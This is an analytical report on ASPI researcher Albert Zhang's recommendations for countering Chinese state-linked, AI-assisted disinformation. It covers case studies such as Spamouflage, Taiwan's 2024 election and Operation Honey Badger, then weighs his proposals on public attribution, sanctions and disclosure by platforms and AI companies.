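# Albert Zhang's policy recommendations on countering state-linked, AI-enabled disinformation

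## Who Albert Zhang is and what his recommendations respond to

Albert Zhang is a researcher who joined the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in 2020 and has investigated covert online campaigns that he and his colleagues trace to the Chinese state. Most of his reports and articles on the subject date from 2022 to 2024, and they end with policy advice. He argues that governments should name and punish those responsible, that platforms and AI companies should publish what they find, and that the outside researchers who detect much of this activity should get data and support.

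Zhang's profile on The Org lists a bachelor's degree in mathematical physics, a master's in pure mathematics and a law degree, all from the University of Melbourne. It still gives ASPI as his employer, but the profile is undated and the newest of the texts below is from November 2024, so his current job is uncertain.

ASPI is a Canberra think tank, founded in 2001, whose main task is to give the Australian government ideas on defence, security and strategic policy. It describes itself as independent and non-partisan, and it names its funders in its publications. One funder, the US State Department's Global Engagement Center, an office for countering foreign disinformation, paid for two of the reports below.

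Zhang repeatedly uses the terms "influence operation" and "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". An influence operation is a planned, usually covert effort to shape what a foreign public or government thinks or decides. In *Gaming public opinion*, Zhang, Hoja and Latimore (2023) count threats and harassment against individuals as part of such operations, which matters when judging whether they work. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the platforms' term for networks of fake or hijacked accounts that act together and hide who runs them.

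Spamouflage is the largest known disinformation network linked to the Chinese state. The analytics firm Graphika coined the name because the accounts posted mostly spam before they turned to politics. The security firm Mandiant calls the same network Dragonbridge. It was active by 2017, and Twitter and Meta first attributed it to China in 2019. It then attacked the Hong Kong protests and Chinese dissidents, and almost all of its likes and shares came from its own accounts. By 2023 it was posting on at least 40 platforms, in languages including Russian and Urdu.

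### The texts

Five publications carry the recommendations:

- July 2022: *Assessing the impact of CCP information operations related to Xinjiang*, on how the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) defends its treatment of the Uyghurs. Zhang wrote it with Tilla Hoja, as Radio Free Asia's *China exploits US social media to push its own Xinjiang narratives* confirms. ASPI's summary, The Strategist's *China’s information operations are silencing and influencing global audiences on Xinjiang* (2022), contains nothing about AI. (The Strategist is ASPI's commentary site.)
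- April 2023: *Gaming public opinion*, with Hoja and Jasmine Latimore. Its survey of Spamouflage ends with a one-sentence forecast that large language models will probably let the CCP run more operations and write more persuasive propaganda. None of the seven recommendations in its summary concerns AI.
- July 2023: a two-part article with his ASPI colleague Danielle Cave. The first part is Zhang and Cave (2023), in *China’s cyber interference narrows in on Australian politics and policy*; the second is The Strategist's *China’s cyber interference and transnational crime groups in Southeast Asia* (2023). AI supplies some profile pictures, and the closing paragraphs of the second part warn of an "AI-saturated world" to come.
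- January 2024: The Strategist's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024). Here AI-generated content is already "a cornerstone" of Chinese influence operations, and some of the advice goes to AI companies by name.
- November 2024: a study of Chinese firms by Zhang, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasive Technologies in China*. ASPI's newsletter lists the authors as Daria Impiombato, Nathan Attrill, Zhang, Fergus Ryan and Bethany Allen.

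The last of these covers much more than disinformation. It defines persuasive technologies as digital systems that shape attitudes and behaviour by exploiting people's physiological and cognitive reactions, and it includes neurotechnology and virtual-reality headsets as well as generative AI. One of its examples is Midu, a company whose generative tools help Chinese government bureaus manage public opinion. The companion article in ASPI's The Strategist, *It's not too late to regulate persuasive technologies* (2024), acknowledges that most of the case studies concern uses inside China and presents them as signs of how the technologies might be used abroad. So although Zhang writes mostly about AI from January 2024, his detailed evidence of its use on a foreign public comes largely from one article about one election.

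### Australia, 2023

The campaign that Zhang and Cave described in July 2023 ran on Twitter (now X), YouTube, Facebook, Reddit, Instagram and blogs, mostly in English and Mandarin. It focused on Australian issues: the upcoming referendum on an Indigenous Voice to parliament, the robodebt welfare scandal, mortgage stress, and banks that had supposedly abandoned regional towns. Some of the content was true. Operators copied posts from real Australians and added popular hashtags such as #auspol so that strangers would see them.

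ASPI was itself a target. Zhang and Cave counted more than 70 new accounts impersonating the institute's official Twitter account. Many first posted genuine ASPI material to win trust, then began misrepresenting its research, staff and funding in daily posts. On YouTube, 35 of the first 50 results for the institute's name in Mandarin came from the campaign. Zhang and Cave were writing in part about an attack on their own employer and colleagues, which gave them a close view of it and a stake in how seriously the Australian government took it.

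AI played a small part. The accounts used AI-generated images of faces, artworks, animals and horse riders as profile pictures, an easy way to fill out a fake persona without stealing anyone's photograph. The second part of the investigation found similar images on accounts advertising Warner International, an illegal online casino apparently run from northern Myanmar. Dozens of accounts also shared the same first tweet, and some of those had posted CCP propaganda. Zhang and Cave inferred that the propaganda and casino accounts probably came from the same pool. They left open whether Chinese agencies had bought accounts from criminals or both groups used the same contractors.

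Most of the accounts drew little or no response. But the Commonwealth Bank's official account replied to one that had complained about branch closures, and a business owner with more than 22,000 followers replied to a post from an account with four.

### Taiwan, January 2024

On 13 January 2024, Taiwan elected Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), the party Beijing most wanted to lose. Five days later, Zhang published an article in The Strategist identifying at least two China-based groups that had tried to prevent Lai's victory.

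One was probably Spamouflage. From 2 January its accounts promoted "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", a 318-page document that falsely accused the outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. Someone had uploaded it to Zenodo, an open repository for research data, and removed most of the metadata. What remained showed that the author had used a word processor common only in mainland China. Between 4 and 10 January, Spamouflage channels posted at least 490 YouTube videos about the document before YouTube suspended them. At least one video appeared to feature a talking avatar that D-ID, a US-based company, offered only to paying customers. Another seemed to come from Weta365, an app made by the Chinese AI company Mobvoi, whose investors include Google and Volkswagen. Zhang did not suggest that D-ID knew who its customer was.

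The other group used forged leaks. On 7 January an anonymous user of BreachForums, a site for hackers, uploaded a DNA test that supposedly proved Lai had an illegitimate child. The forgery was poor, with misaligned columns of figures and a blank space for the laboratory's conclusion. Fake accounts still mentioned the child nearly 20,000 times, including more than 13,000 times on 12 January, the day before the vote. Nearly all the X accounts involved had reposted a profile that Meta had already tied to a Chinese network posing as Indian citizens.

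Zhang's evidence of AI use in this operation is limited. He matched two of the 490 videos to particular avatar tools and cited the *Taipei Times* for the broader observation that the videos contained AI-generated content. He reported no AI use behind the DNA test. That part of the operation needed a forged document and fake accounts, both available long before 2024.

### The YouTube network

A month before the vote, ASPI had published a report on a Chinese-themed network with a far bigger audience. Jacinta Keast, not Zhang, wrote it, according to Radio Free Asia's *China uses AI to generate propaganda on YouTube, report finds*. In his Taiwan article, Zhang cites the ASPI report's figures as a warning of what Spamouflage might achieve with the same tools.

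According to The Strategist's *Shadow Play* (2023), at least 30 YouTube channels had produced more than 4,500 videos since about mid-2022, with just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. That is an average of about 27,000 views per video. The video essays used an AI voice and stock footage to argue that China was winning the technology war, or that the United States was close to collapse. After ASPI passed on its findings, YouTube took down 19 channels, ten for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and nine for spam.

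ASPI could not tell whether the views were real, artificially inflated or a mixture, though the comments showed signs of a genuine audience, some of whom complained to the channels that the voices sounded artificial. The operator did not behave like any known state actor, and ASPI's preliminary guess was that it was a commercial company with some state direction, funding or encouragement. Keast told Radio Free Asia that a purely commercial operator would have tried harder to make money from the channels, which suggests state involvement but does not prove it. The Record's *Pro-China influence operation gained YouTube following, researchers find* described an audience of this size as rare for influence operations, so it is a poor guide to what Spamouflage usually achieves.

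### Do the operations change minds?

Zhang would have governments and companies spend money and political capital, which raises the question of whether the threat is large enough to justify his recommendations. A sceptic could point to his own assessment of Taiwan's election, in which he judged that Chinese propaganda probably had minimal effect on the result. He credited this mainly to Taiwan's civil society groups and partly to its government. The DPP did lose its legislative majority, but Zhang thought voters' discontent with domestic policy and the cost of living was a likelier cause than Chinese propaganda. He also said that the propaganda's effectiveness was hard to assess and that more research on Taiwanese opinion would help.

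The earlier work is less consistent on this point. In April 2023 Zhang and colleagues described Chinese operations as "increasingly effective", but three months later Zhang and Cave reported that most accounts in the Australian campaign got little or no engagement. In the Xinjiang study, Zhang and Hoja found that Chinese state media and diplomats, posting openly, wrote 60.3% of the 400 Facebook posts about Xinjiang with the most interactions. On Twitter they wrote only 5.5% of the top 1,000 tweets, and accounts that Twitter later suspended for manipulation wrote another 4%. Openly attributed posts accounted for most of the propaganda reach that Zhang and Hoja could measure. They suspected covert help too, because the official Facebook posts drew fewer comments than other posts with similar totals of likes and shares, which fake amplification could explain.

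Zhang's main reason for concern in the Taiwan article is that Taiwan is unusually well defended, and the CCP will probably try the same methods on more divided electorates. Before India's election, some of the accounts that attacked Lai were already posting against India's governing party, in posts aimed at the troubled state of Manipur. His forecast is reasonable, but the Taiwan evidence can't confirm it.

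His better argument is that much of this activity aims to frighten particular people into silence, and view counts don't measure whether this works. Spamouflage accounts have harassed women of Asian heritage who work on China, including the ASPI researcher Vicky Xu, with impersonation, sexual smears and threats. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the women later cut back their presence online or wrote about their distress. This harm doesn't depend on persuading voters, so it would justify a response even if every campaign aimed at elections failed.

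The evidence from 2026 has not overturned the sceptical view that these campaigns reach few people. In April DFRLab, a research group that tracks online influence campaigns, reported that a Spamouflage network was targeting elections to the Tibetan parliament-in-exile with growing sophistication but limited reach. Reach is necessary for persuasion but doesn't prove it. To find out whether a campaign changed opinions, researchers would have to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't, rather than count accounts, posts or views.

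### What AI has changed since

The clearest change is in how operators produce text. Jao (2026), in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, describes a post on a Chinese content farm that still contained a line of its AI prompt, instructing the model to write for a Taiwanese audience, use Traditional Chinese and keep to 500 words. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but a team led by political scientist Austin Wang found it in the editing history. The line is good evidence of the intended readers, but by itself it doesn't show who commissioned the article or whether anyone in Taiwan read it. Jao adds that other operations linked to China have used language models for planning as well as writing.

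In February 2026 X suspended an alleged pro-China AI network after Clemson University researchers identified 130 accounts posing as ordinary people in Australia, the United States and the Philippines, according to ASPI's *X’s pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026). A later removal of Chinese automated accounts prompted DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026), to ask what the United States had lost by dismantling its defences against such campaigns. The uncertainty over who ran the YouTube channels now applies more widely. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile influence peddling, slopaganda style* (September 2026) describes a blurring line between state propaganda and commercial "AI slop", the low-quality generated content that fills social media feeds.

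But not every operation is automated. In March 2026 Meta reported that it had disrupted a China-based network that posed as Taiwanese through local proxy connections and spent about $15,000 on advertising. Jao notes that people appear to have coordinated it by hand.

For Zhang's purposes, language models' effect on detection may matter more than any gain in persuasiveness. He and Cave linked accounts through repeated first tweets, recycled pictures and a machine translation that broke off mid-word. A language model can remove those clues by giving every account its own wording and fluent English. Zhang and colleagues had warned in 2023 that relying on behavioural patterns and operators' accidental leaks was not a viable long-term strategy. Three years later, Wang's team still depended on such a leak to catch the content farm, where someone had forgotten to delete a line.

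## Naming and sanctioning those responsible

Public attribution means openly stating, with evidence, which state, agency or company is behind an influence operation. Zhang wants governments to do this much more often. Zhang and colleagues observed in April 2023 that governments had rarely publicly attributed Chinese operations, leaving think tanks, platforms and security firms to do it. They suspected that some governments and companies kept quiet for political or commercial reasons.

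### The case for attribution

Zhang expects public naming to deter state-linked disinformation. Covert accounts let Beijing attack a foreign company or a military base while its diplomats deny any involvement. Zhang and colleagues cite a smear campaign against Australian and North American rare-earth miners, arguing that the governments concerned could not take it to the World Trade Organization because Beijing could plausibly deny it. A government that publishes proof removes that deniability and can then make the operation diplomatically damaging for Beijing. Zhang called public naming "an easy win" in his evidence of 20 April 2023, which is quoted in *Chapter 5* by the Senate Select Committee on Foreign Interference through Social Media.

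Zhang also expects naming those responsible to inform the public and the likely targets, a benefit that doesn't depend on Beijing changing its behaviour. The Commonwealth Bank, which replied to a fake customer in 2023, might have ignored the account if someone had warned it that Australian banks were a target. But such a warning only has to describe the campaign, and works almost as well without naming a Chinese agency.

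Identifying the agency matters more for choosing a response. Zhang and colleagues list ten kinds of Chinese body that may run covert accounts, from the army and the security ministries to state media and private companies. If the police are responsible, for instance, foreign police forces can complain to them directly. In July 2023 Zhang and Cave, writing in The Strategist, urged the Australian Federal Police to raise foreign interference in its regular meetings with Chinese counterparts and to reconsider how it shares intelligence with China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police. That advice would make little sense if the army ran the accounts.

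Zhang and colleagues say that to name and sanction those responsible, governments need verifiable evidence that will persuade other countries, which may mean declassifying intelligence. But declassification can show operators which mistake exposed them.

Zhang and Cave wanted Australia's Department of Home Affairs to lead the work on cyber-enabled foreign interference, the Australian policy term for covert or deceptive online interference by a foreign power. They wanted the federal police, the foreign affairs department and the intelligence agencies to help identify perpetrators publicly "when appropriate".

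The Australian government had already accepted the principle of naming those responsible. In February 2023, according to the Lowy Institute, then home affairs minister Clare O'Neil promised a framework for attribution so that Australia could "name and shame" perpetrators. In May, Australia and its Five Eyes intelligence partners publicly linked Volt Typhoon, a group that had broken into critical infrastructure, to the Chinese government, according to The Strategist's *Recent Chinese cyber intrusions signal a strategic shift* (2023). Zhang wanted the government to be as open about propaganda and harassment as it had been about this hacking.

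### Operation Honey Badger

Zhang and colleagues' main case study shows how much an outside team can learn from public data. From 2021 a network of fake accounts spread claims that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were irresponsibly hacking China and other countries. For 2022 alone ASPI collected 3,560 tweets, 209 forum posts, 126 Reddit posts, 71 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, and a few dozen posts from blogs and Facebook. Posting peaked just after 23 February 2022, when Pangu Lab, a team affiliated with the Chinese cybersecurity company Qi An Xin, accused a group linked to the NSA of a decade of hacking. ASPI could not verify the claims about American spying, but it didn't need to, because its case rested on the fake accounts spreading them.

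The accounts were fairly easy to link to Spamouflage. They reused its material and were active during Beijing office hours, with a lunch break from noon to two. Some had previously harassed journalists of Asian descent.

An operator inadvertently revealed the operation's name by tweeting a screenshot of a browser window with an open tab showing a spreadsheet titled "XX Operation Honey Badger … diffusion work report". Chinese officials often put "XX" in document templates where the name of a city should go, so Zhang and colleagues suggested that units in several cities were doing the same work. The title is good evidence that a bureaucracy was involved, but it doesn't identify which one.

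To locate the operators, ASPI searched Chinese platforms for the same material. One image, a screenshot of an article about "the diseases of American hegemony", had attracted almost no attention on Western sites, so ordinary Chinese users probably hadn't copied it from there. Searches for the image and for similar phrases turned up more than 200 further accounts. Chinese platforms have displayed users' locations since 2022, partly to stop outsiders from posing as locals. ASPI used these locations to trace eight posts to Yancheng in Jiangsu Province, eight to Nanjing (the provincial capital), seven to Zhenjiang and five to Beijing.

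The case for Yancheng depends on individual slips, because those numbers don't single out the city. One account used Weibo's check-in function there, and the owner of another, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, called the city "my hometown".

The link to the Yancheng police is weaker. One account followed only the city's traffic police, and another only the Ministry of Public Security and its newspaper. *The Washington Post*, working from ASPI's list, found one account with an apparent selfie of a police officer and another with a photograph of a police station in Yancheng. Anyone can follow the police or copy a picture, and Zhang and colleagues said they could not be fully confident that the Yancheng police ran the accounts.

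They also noticed that most posts appeared during office hours, whereas Chinese officials who comment covertly tend to do it after work. Their best guess was that police officers helped coordinate the campaign, while either a commercial firm or commentators hired by the local internet regulator did the posting. The person behind the Zhihu account was probably a part-time student.

The evidence against Qi An Xin is weaker still. Under an earlier name, the company had signed a cooperation agreement with the Yancheng police. Fake accounts promoted its Pangu Lab report, and it stood to gain if foreign customers feared American hacking. One fake account posted a map from the report in a slightly different layout with a dark border, as if someone had taken a screenshot of it before publication. But Chinese state media had published maps with a similar layout, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged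 that the account's operator might have taken the screenshot from a word processor.

A contract and a motive don't show that Qi An Xin took part. Zhang and colleagues' wording on the company ranges from "may be" to "probably", but the evidence supports only "may be". By their own standard, a government could have announced that a Spamouflage campaign was running partly from Jiangsu, but could not have named the company.

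### What prosecutors could add

Days before ASPI published, the US Department of Justice unsealed a criminal complaint charging 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with using thousands of fake personas to threaten Chinese dissidents and spread propaganda meant to divide Americans. The Strategist's *CCP’s increasingly sophisticated cyber-enabled influence operation* (2023) called the complaint the first definitive public attribution of covert social media activity to a specific Chinese agency.

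The prosecutors had the operators' internal messages. In January 2024 Zhang cited these messages in The Strategist as evidence that Spamouflage coordinates with the foreign ministry and with the United Front Work Department, the party body that cultivates allies outside the CCP. ASPI could not have learned this by searching Weibo. The complaint makes police involvement in such operations much more credible, but it doesn't confirm ASPI's suspicions about Yancheng or Qi An Xin. No court is likely to test the complaint's allegations while the officers stay in China.

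Critics of ASPI often point to its lack of inside data. The Australian Citizens Party, a minor party that Zhang and Cave said the 2023 network had promoted, calls ASPI's evidentiary standards "very low" and complains that ASPI could not check Twitter's own records. The party has an obvious interest in discrediting the finding, but its point about the records is fair. It is also a reason to want attribution from governments, which can demand records that a think tank never sees.

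### A harder case: the 2026 deepfakes

On 9 September 2026 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported on a foreign network of deepfakes (realistic AI fabrications of real people) showing Australian politicians. State and commercial motives are hard to separate here, because a fake video of a politician can earn advertising money whatever its message, and a state can hire a firm that also makes such videos for profit.

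Zhang's demand for verifiable evidence would stop a government from blaming a state based on the videos' content alone. Material that suits a foreign government may still come from someone who posts it because outrage attracts clicks. Investigators would need firmer evidence, such as payments, instructions or servers shared with a known state operation.

While the investigation continued, the government could publish what it already knew about which videos were fake, which accounts spread them and, if possible, which country they came from. It could also state how confident it was about who was behind them, as intelligence agencies do. This would warn voters without diplomatic harm. Zhang doesn't say how certain a government should be before it goes further, which is the key decision in a mixed case like this one.

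### Spamouflage carried on

The most obvious objection to attribution is that it has already been tried, without apparent success. Twitter and Meta linked Spamouflage to China in 2019, and four years later Zhang and colleagues wrote that the CCP "appears undeterred".

Zhang could answer that nobody had properly tried naming those responsible, since the companies had blamed the Chinese state in general and most governments had said nothing. That was reasonable until April 2023, when a US government complaint identified a ministry and individual officers. By July, Zhang and Cave were describing a new iteration of the network that was targeting Australian politics. It went on to attack Taiwan's ruling party before the January 2024 election, and it was still active in 2026. Nothing in its behaviour suggests that the complaint deterred it, though it might have grown faster otherwise.

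Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the CCP may gain from running operations that are easy to detect, because each discovery brings bad publicity for Facebook or Twitter and could push users towards Chinese-owned platforms such as TikTok. If so, exposing an operation would help achieve part of its aim. They offer this only as a possibility and don't apply it to their own advice, but it fits badly with their description of public naming as an easy win.

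The alternatives to public attribution are poor, though. The federal police told the Senate committee that they had never charged anyone under Australia's 2018 foreign interference law for interference through social media. Their biggest difficulty was proving that a foreign state or its proxy was involved. The Law Council of Australia thought the offences were unlikely to be widely used when the conduct happens overseas. A public statement needs good evidence, but it doesn't require a trial. Together, this and its value as a warning make a better argument for attribution than deterrence does.

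### Two sanctions proposals

Zhang has twice recommended sanctions, aimed at different people each time.

In July 2022 he and Hoja proposed in The Strategist that economic sanctions for serious human rights abuses also cover distributors of disinformation and foreign propaganda who "silence, intimidate and continue the abuse". Radio Free Asia, summarising the full report, specified that the people being silenced were victims and survivors of rights violations. It also listed a vaguer proposal for governments to impede China's propaganda resources.

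The EU, the UK, Canada and the US had already imposed coordinated sanctions on CCP officials over Xinjiang. Beijing responded by sanctioning elected politicians and think tanks, according to The Strategist's *China’s disinformation on Xinjiang is political warfare, not diplomacy*. Extending the coordinated sanctions would therefore probably bring more retaliation.

Deciding who counts as a distributor is difficult. Chinese diplomats and state media posted much of the most popular Facebook content about Xinjiang under their own names. Democracies generally tolerate propaganda even from hostile states, such as a diplomat's cheerful video of Uyghur dancers, but threatening a former detainee's family is quite different. The reference to silencing and intimidation suggests that Zhang and Hoja had conduct of that kind in mind. A sanctions law would have to make that limit explicit, or governments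 could use it against speech they merely dislike.

In July 2023, Zhang and Cave called for joint Magnitsky-style sanctions, meaning asset freezes and travel bans on named people or bodies for a type of conduct, whatever their country. The targets would be leading figures in Chinese organised crime, along with members of the political elite in Cambodia and Myanmar who have ties to compounds where trafficked workers run online scams. Zhang and Cave argued that disrupting those businesses would also disrupt an industry that produces fake accounts for states.

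The evidence for the connection was suggestive. An account called "Neda", which attacked Australian politicians, had the same profile picture and cover photo as one advertising the Warner International casino. Other accounts on both sides used cartoons from the Bored Ape collection, though these are popular with all kinds of spammers. Chinese police had also investigated the casino and arrested people connected with it. So if the Ministry of Public Security was buying accounts from the casino's network, directly or through a contractor, one part of the police was buying from a business that another part was trying to shut down. That is possible in such a large bureaucracy, but it is a reason not to treat the gangs as an arm of the state.

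Even if the link is real, sanctions might barely affect propaganda. Zhang and Cave describe such accounts as cheap and mass-produced, which suggests that a buyer who lost one supplier could find another. Forced labour and fraud are stronger grounds for the sanctions because they do not depend on whether the compounds sold any accounts.

Neither proposal asks for sanctions on the Chinese agencies that run influence operations. The 2022 proposal could cover state broadcasters or officials if they intimidated victims, but it doesn't name any. The 2023 proposal targets criminals and their protectors in other countries. Between the two, in April 2023, Zhang and colleagues made seven recommendations. None mentioned sanctions, though they did want governments to name the "state and non-state" bodies involved.

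### Investment in Chinese AI

In January 2024, after matching an anti-DPP video to Mobvoi's avatar app, Weta365, Zhang also urged Western governments and companies to reassess their investments in China's AI industry where the products were likely to be used for political warfare. He argued that any Chinese AI company successful enough to reward its investors will have technology that the CCP wants for its military or intelligence services, and that China's National Intelligence Law will oblige the company to cooperate. He concluded that no investment in the sector is low-risk.

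The legal argument is stronger than the Mobvoi example. A propagandist can use Mobvoi's app as an ordinary customer, just as Spamouflage apparently used D-ID's. A case study Zhang found on the Weta365 website shows only that Chinese police were customers who used the app for training videos, though he took it as a hint of deeper cooperation. The word "reassess" is also mild, given that Zhang thinks every investment in the sector is risky.

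The US government was already moving in this direction. In August 2023, five months before Zhang's article, President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in some Chinese AI companies. The rules took effect in January 2025.

### The Senate inquiry and the government's reply

The committee that heard Zhang in April 2023 was examining foreign interference through social media. Its final report that August had support from both major parties and made 17 recommendations, two of which addressed the same issues as Zhang's advice on leadership, naming and sanctions. The committee recommended that the government give one body lead responsibility for countering cyber-enabled foreign interference (Recommendation 7). It also recommended that the government clarify that Magnitsky-style cyber sanctions could apply to those responsible, changing the law if necessary, and set up trusted frameworks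 for public attribution (Recommendation 9).

Many witnesses besides ASPI argued for a lead agency. Peter Murphy, of Australian Supporters of Democracy in Iran, said that when he tried to report interference, the federal police sent him to the New South Wales police, who sent him back. He eventually went to the federal police in person. ASPI argued that such confusion discourages victims from reporting and does not deter perpetrators.

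In June 2024 the Australian Government (2024) only "noted" both recommendations. On a lead agency, it replied that cyber is a "vector for foreign interference, not a threat in and of itself", and that a National Counter Foreign Interference Coordinator already handles the whole problem with support from a centre inside Home Affairs. That partly meets Zhang and Cave's request for Home Affairs to lead. But in the same reply the government divides the work among several bodies, including the domestic security service, the signals intelligence agency, the communications department and the electoral commission, so someone in Murphy's position would still struggle to know whom to call.

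The government said that its cyber sanctions powers cover people who cause "significant cyber incidents", and that it had used them against a Russian over the theft of data from the health insurer Medibank. The committee had asked for certainty, but the government said only that these powers and other sanctions frameworks might apply to foreign interference in some circumstances. In its answer to recommendation 9, the government also did not mention public attribution, although its minister had promised a framework for it the year before.

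Australia had already sanctioned people for propaganda. In March 2022 it used its Russia sanctions to list ten people for promoting the Kremlin's false claims about Ukraine. It had no equivalent set of sanctions for China. The precedent suggests that Canberra will punish disinformation when a war has already ruined relations, but it is less useful for predicting how Canberra would treat a major trading partner.

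### Sanctions since 2023

The United States has gone further than Australia, though mainly against countries other than China. In March 2024 it sanctioned two Russian companies over a network of websites that impersonated news outlets. The closest Chinese case is Sichuan Silence, a security firm. Meta had linked its employees to Wilson Edwards, a fake Swiss biologist who attacked an investigation into the origins of Covid-19. The US Treasury sanctioned the firm in December 2024, but for hacking firewalls in 2020.

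Governments have since sanctioned other targets that Zhang and Cave proposed. In September 2024 the US Treasury used its Magnitsky powers against Ly Yong Phat, a Cambodian senator and businessman, over forced labour in scam compounds. In October 2025 the US and UK jointly sanctioned the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with a Chinese-born chairman. These actions closely resemble the July 2023 proposal, but both governments cited trafficking and fraud as their reasons, not the trade in fake accounts.

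A joint sanctions regime against disinformation looks harder to build now than when Zhang first suggested one. Governments would need to agree on who the offenders are, and Washington has begun to use its powers against people who support regulating online platforms. *Sanctions Mid Year Update April 2026* (2026), by the human rights group REDRESS, lists Thierry Breton among the recent American targets. The State Department accused Breton, a former European commissioner who championed the EU's rules for online platforms, of censoring Americans.

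## Disclosure by social media platforms and AI companies

Social media companies hold evidence that outside investigators rarely see, such as the IP addresses an account logs in from. Zhang wants the companies to use this evidence against influence operations and publish more of what they find. Most of the detail comes from the April 2023 report, and he added proposals for AI companies in January 2024.

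### Hiding engagement figures

Zhang and colleagues propose that platforms stop showing follower counts, likes and views to suspicious accounts that break their rules. Covert operators' superiors want results, and these figures are the easiest results to show. Without the figures, operators would find it harder to tell which posts worked, or to prove that any had.

The main evidence is a tender from the propaganda department of Hangzhou's party committee. It asked bidders to add 800,000 followers within a year to the city's "Hangzhoufeel" accounts on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and one other platform. In January 2023 the Twitter account had just under 110,000 followers. Many of those gained in 2021 were older accounts that mostly posted spam, so someone may have bought them in bulk.

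The tender shows a Chinese government body paying for followers, but Hangzhoufeel mostly posts flattering pictures of Hangzhou. Zhang and colleagues only suspected that Beijing judged covert operations in the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provided better evidence three years later. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on covert campaigns. One report recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts had drawn more than 300 shares or comments.

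The same user also reported that dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. A platform can't hide these changes from the people harassing them. In *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, OpenAI told readers who still measure China's operations by likes and retweets, "you're missing the point".

There is also a practical problem, because likes are usually public and an operator could check them from a second account unless the platform hid them from everyone. The operator would then know that the platform had noticed, and suspending the account would be simpler. Zhang and colleagues point out that fake followers stop Hangzhoufeel's operators from learning what real users like, which may even help defenders.

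Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar policy for open propaganda. Platforms could hide the engagement figures of official accounts from China, North Korea and Iran until those countries let their citizens use the platforms. This is easier to apply because the accounts' owners are known, and readers would no longer mistake bought popularity for genuine popularity. But researchers need the figures, as Zhang and Hoja did when they ranked Facebook posts by interactions in their study of Xinjiang propaganda, so platforms would have to supply them some other way.

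### Matching accounts across platforms

A campaign that loses its Facebook accounts can continue elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues want platforms to share the email and IP addresses behind known influence operations as hashed lists. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody can run the function backwards.

Suppose Facebook removes a fake account run from the IP address 203.0.113.25, which hashes to 41ab (real hashes are much longer). Facebook sends Reddit only the hash. Reddit hashes its own users' IP addresses, and if one matches, it knows which account to examine. Reddit should not be able to work out the address behind a hash that has no match.

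Zhang and colleagues say that this would share information without revealing anyone's identity, but that is wrong for plain hashes of IP addresses. An address in IPv4, the older and still common format, has 32 binary digits, so there are only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. Anyone with the list could hash them all and find the matches. One modern graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so this would take about 4.3 seconds. Email addresses are harder to guess, but an attacker could try the billions already circulating in leaked databases.

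Mixing a secret key into each hash would protect the list from thieves, though not from the companies that share the key. A better solution is private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries they have in common without revealing the rest. In one version, each company converts its addresses into numbers, raises each number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number.

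For example, say an address becomes 5 and the prime is 23. Facebook's secret power is 3 and Reddit's is 4:

- Facebook calculates 5³ = 125, which leaves 10, and sends it to Reddit. Reddit calculates 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves 18.
- Reddit calculates 5⁴ = 625, which leaves 4, and sends it to Facebook. Facebook calculates 4³ = 64, which also leaves 18.

The two results match, so both companies hold the address. With numbers hundreds of digits long, neither can work out the other's secret power. Reddit could still cheat by entering all 4.3 billion addresses as its own, so the companies would need to limit the size of their lists or let an outsider audit them.

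A match alone would justify an investigation but not a ban, because many people can share one IP address through a mobile network or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. The Chinese operators that OpenAI has caught used VPNs.

Zhang and colleagues also want platforms to work with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to shut down the servers, VPNs and hijacked household devices that hide operators' locations. This may be the more useful idea, because operators can often open new accounts for free but have to pay for a new network of servers.

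Sharing information achieves little if the recipient doesn't act on it. In 2023 Meta published a list of seven X accounts that a Chinese network had acquired. When Zhang wrote about Taiwan's election in January 2024, X had suspended only one of them.

### Compulsory disclosure

In July 2023, Zhang and Cave listed when each company had last disclosed Chinese government activity. Meta had last done so in May 2023, Google in January 2023, and Twitter in October 2022. TikTok and WeChat had never done so. Zhang wants governments to consider making such disclosure compulsory.

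Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to secure disclosure. The lighter option is an industry code, such as the voluntary Australian code on disinformation and misinformation, written by the trade association DIGI. If that failed, the government could bring platforms under critical-infrastructure law, such as Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. They admit that platforms may be less critical than telecommunications or the power grid, but suggest that the prospect of new regulatory burdens might persuade companies to honour the code. In the meantime, they recommend that ministers start calling platforms critical infrastructure, to warn foreign states that interference will bring a proportionate response.

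"Critical infrastructure" is an awkward label for social media platforms, because Spamouflage uses Facebook much as Facebook intended and doesn't stop it from working, as an attack on a power station would. A short law requiring disclosure would be more direct.

Governments and platforms would have to agree on what companies must report. Zhang and colleagues call for "agreed indicators and reporting thresholds" but don't propose any. Companies will sometimes accuse real people if they must report every suspected operation, but may report almost nothing if the duty requires proof of state backing. Governments can't always supply that proof either. In an exchange published in David Van's *Foreign Interference Through Social Media*, the senator asked an official named Hawkins what would indicate foreign interference. Hawkins replied that officials would ask the social media company whether the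 activity came from an official foreign source.

Companies would need staff to find operations before they could disclose them. In return for the new duties, Zhang and colleagues suggest capped tax deductions for companies that keep teams working on influence operations. Businesses can normally deduct wages, so the incentive would have to go beyond the usual deduction. Zhang and Cave also want companies to publish how many people they assign to this work, ideally under global standards like those for financial reporting. Without these figures, a company with few investigators could truthfully report that it had found nothing. In June, Tech Policy Press (2026) described platforms' trust and safety teams as "significantly degraded".

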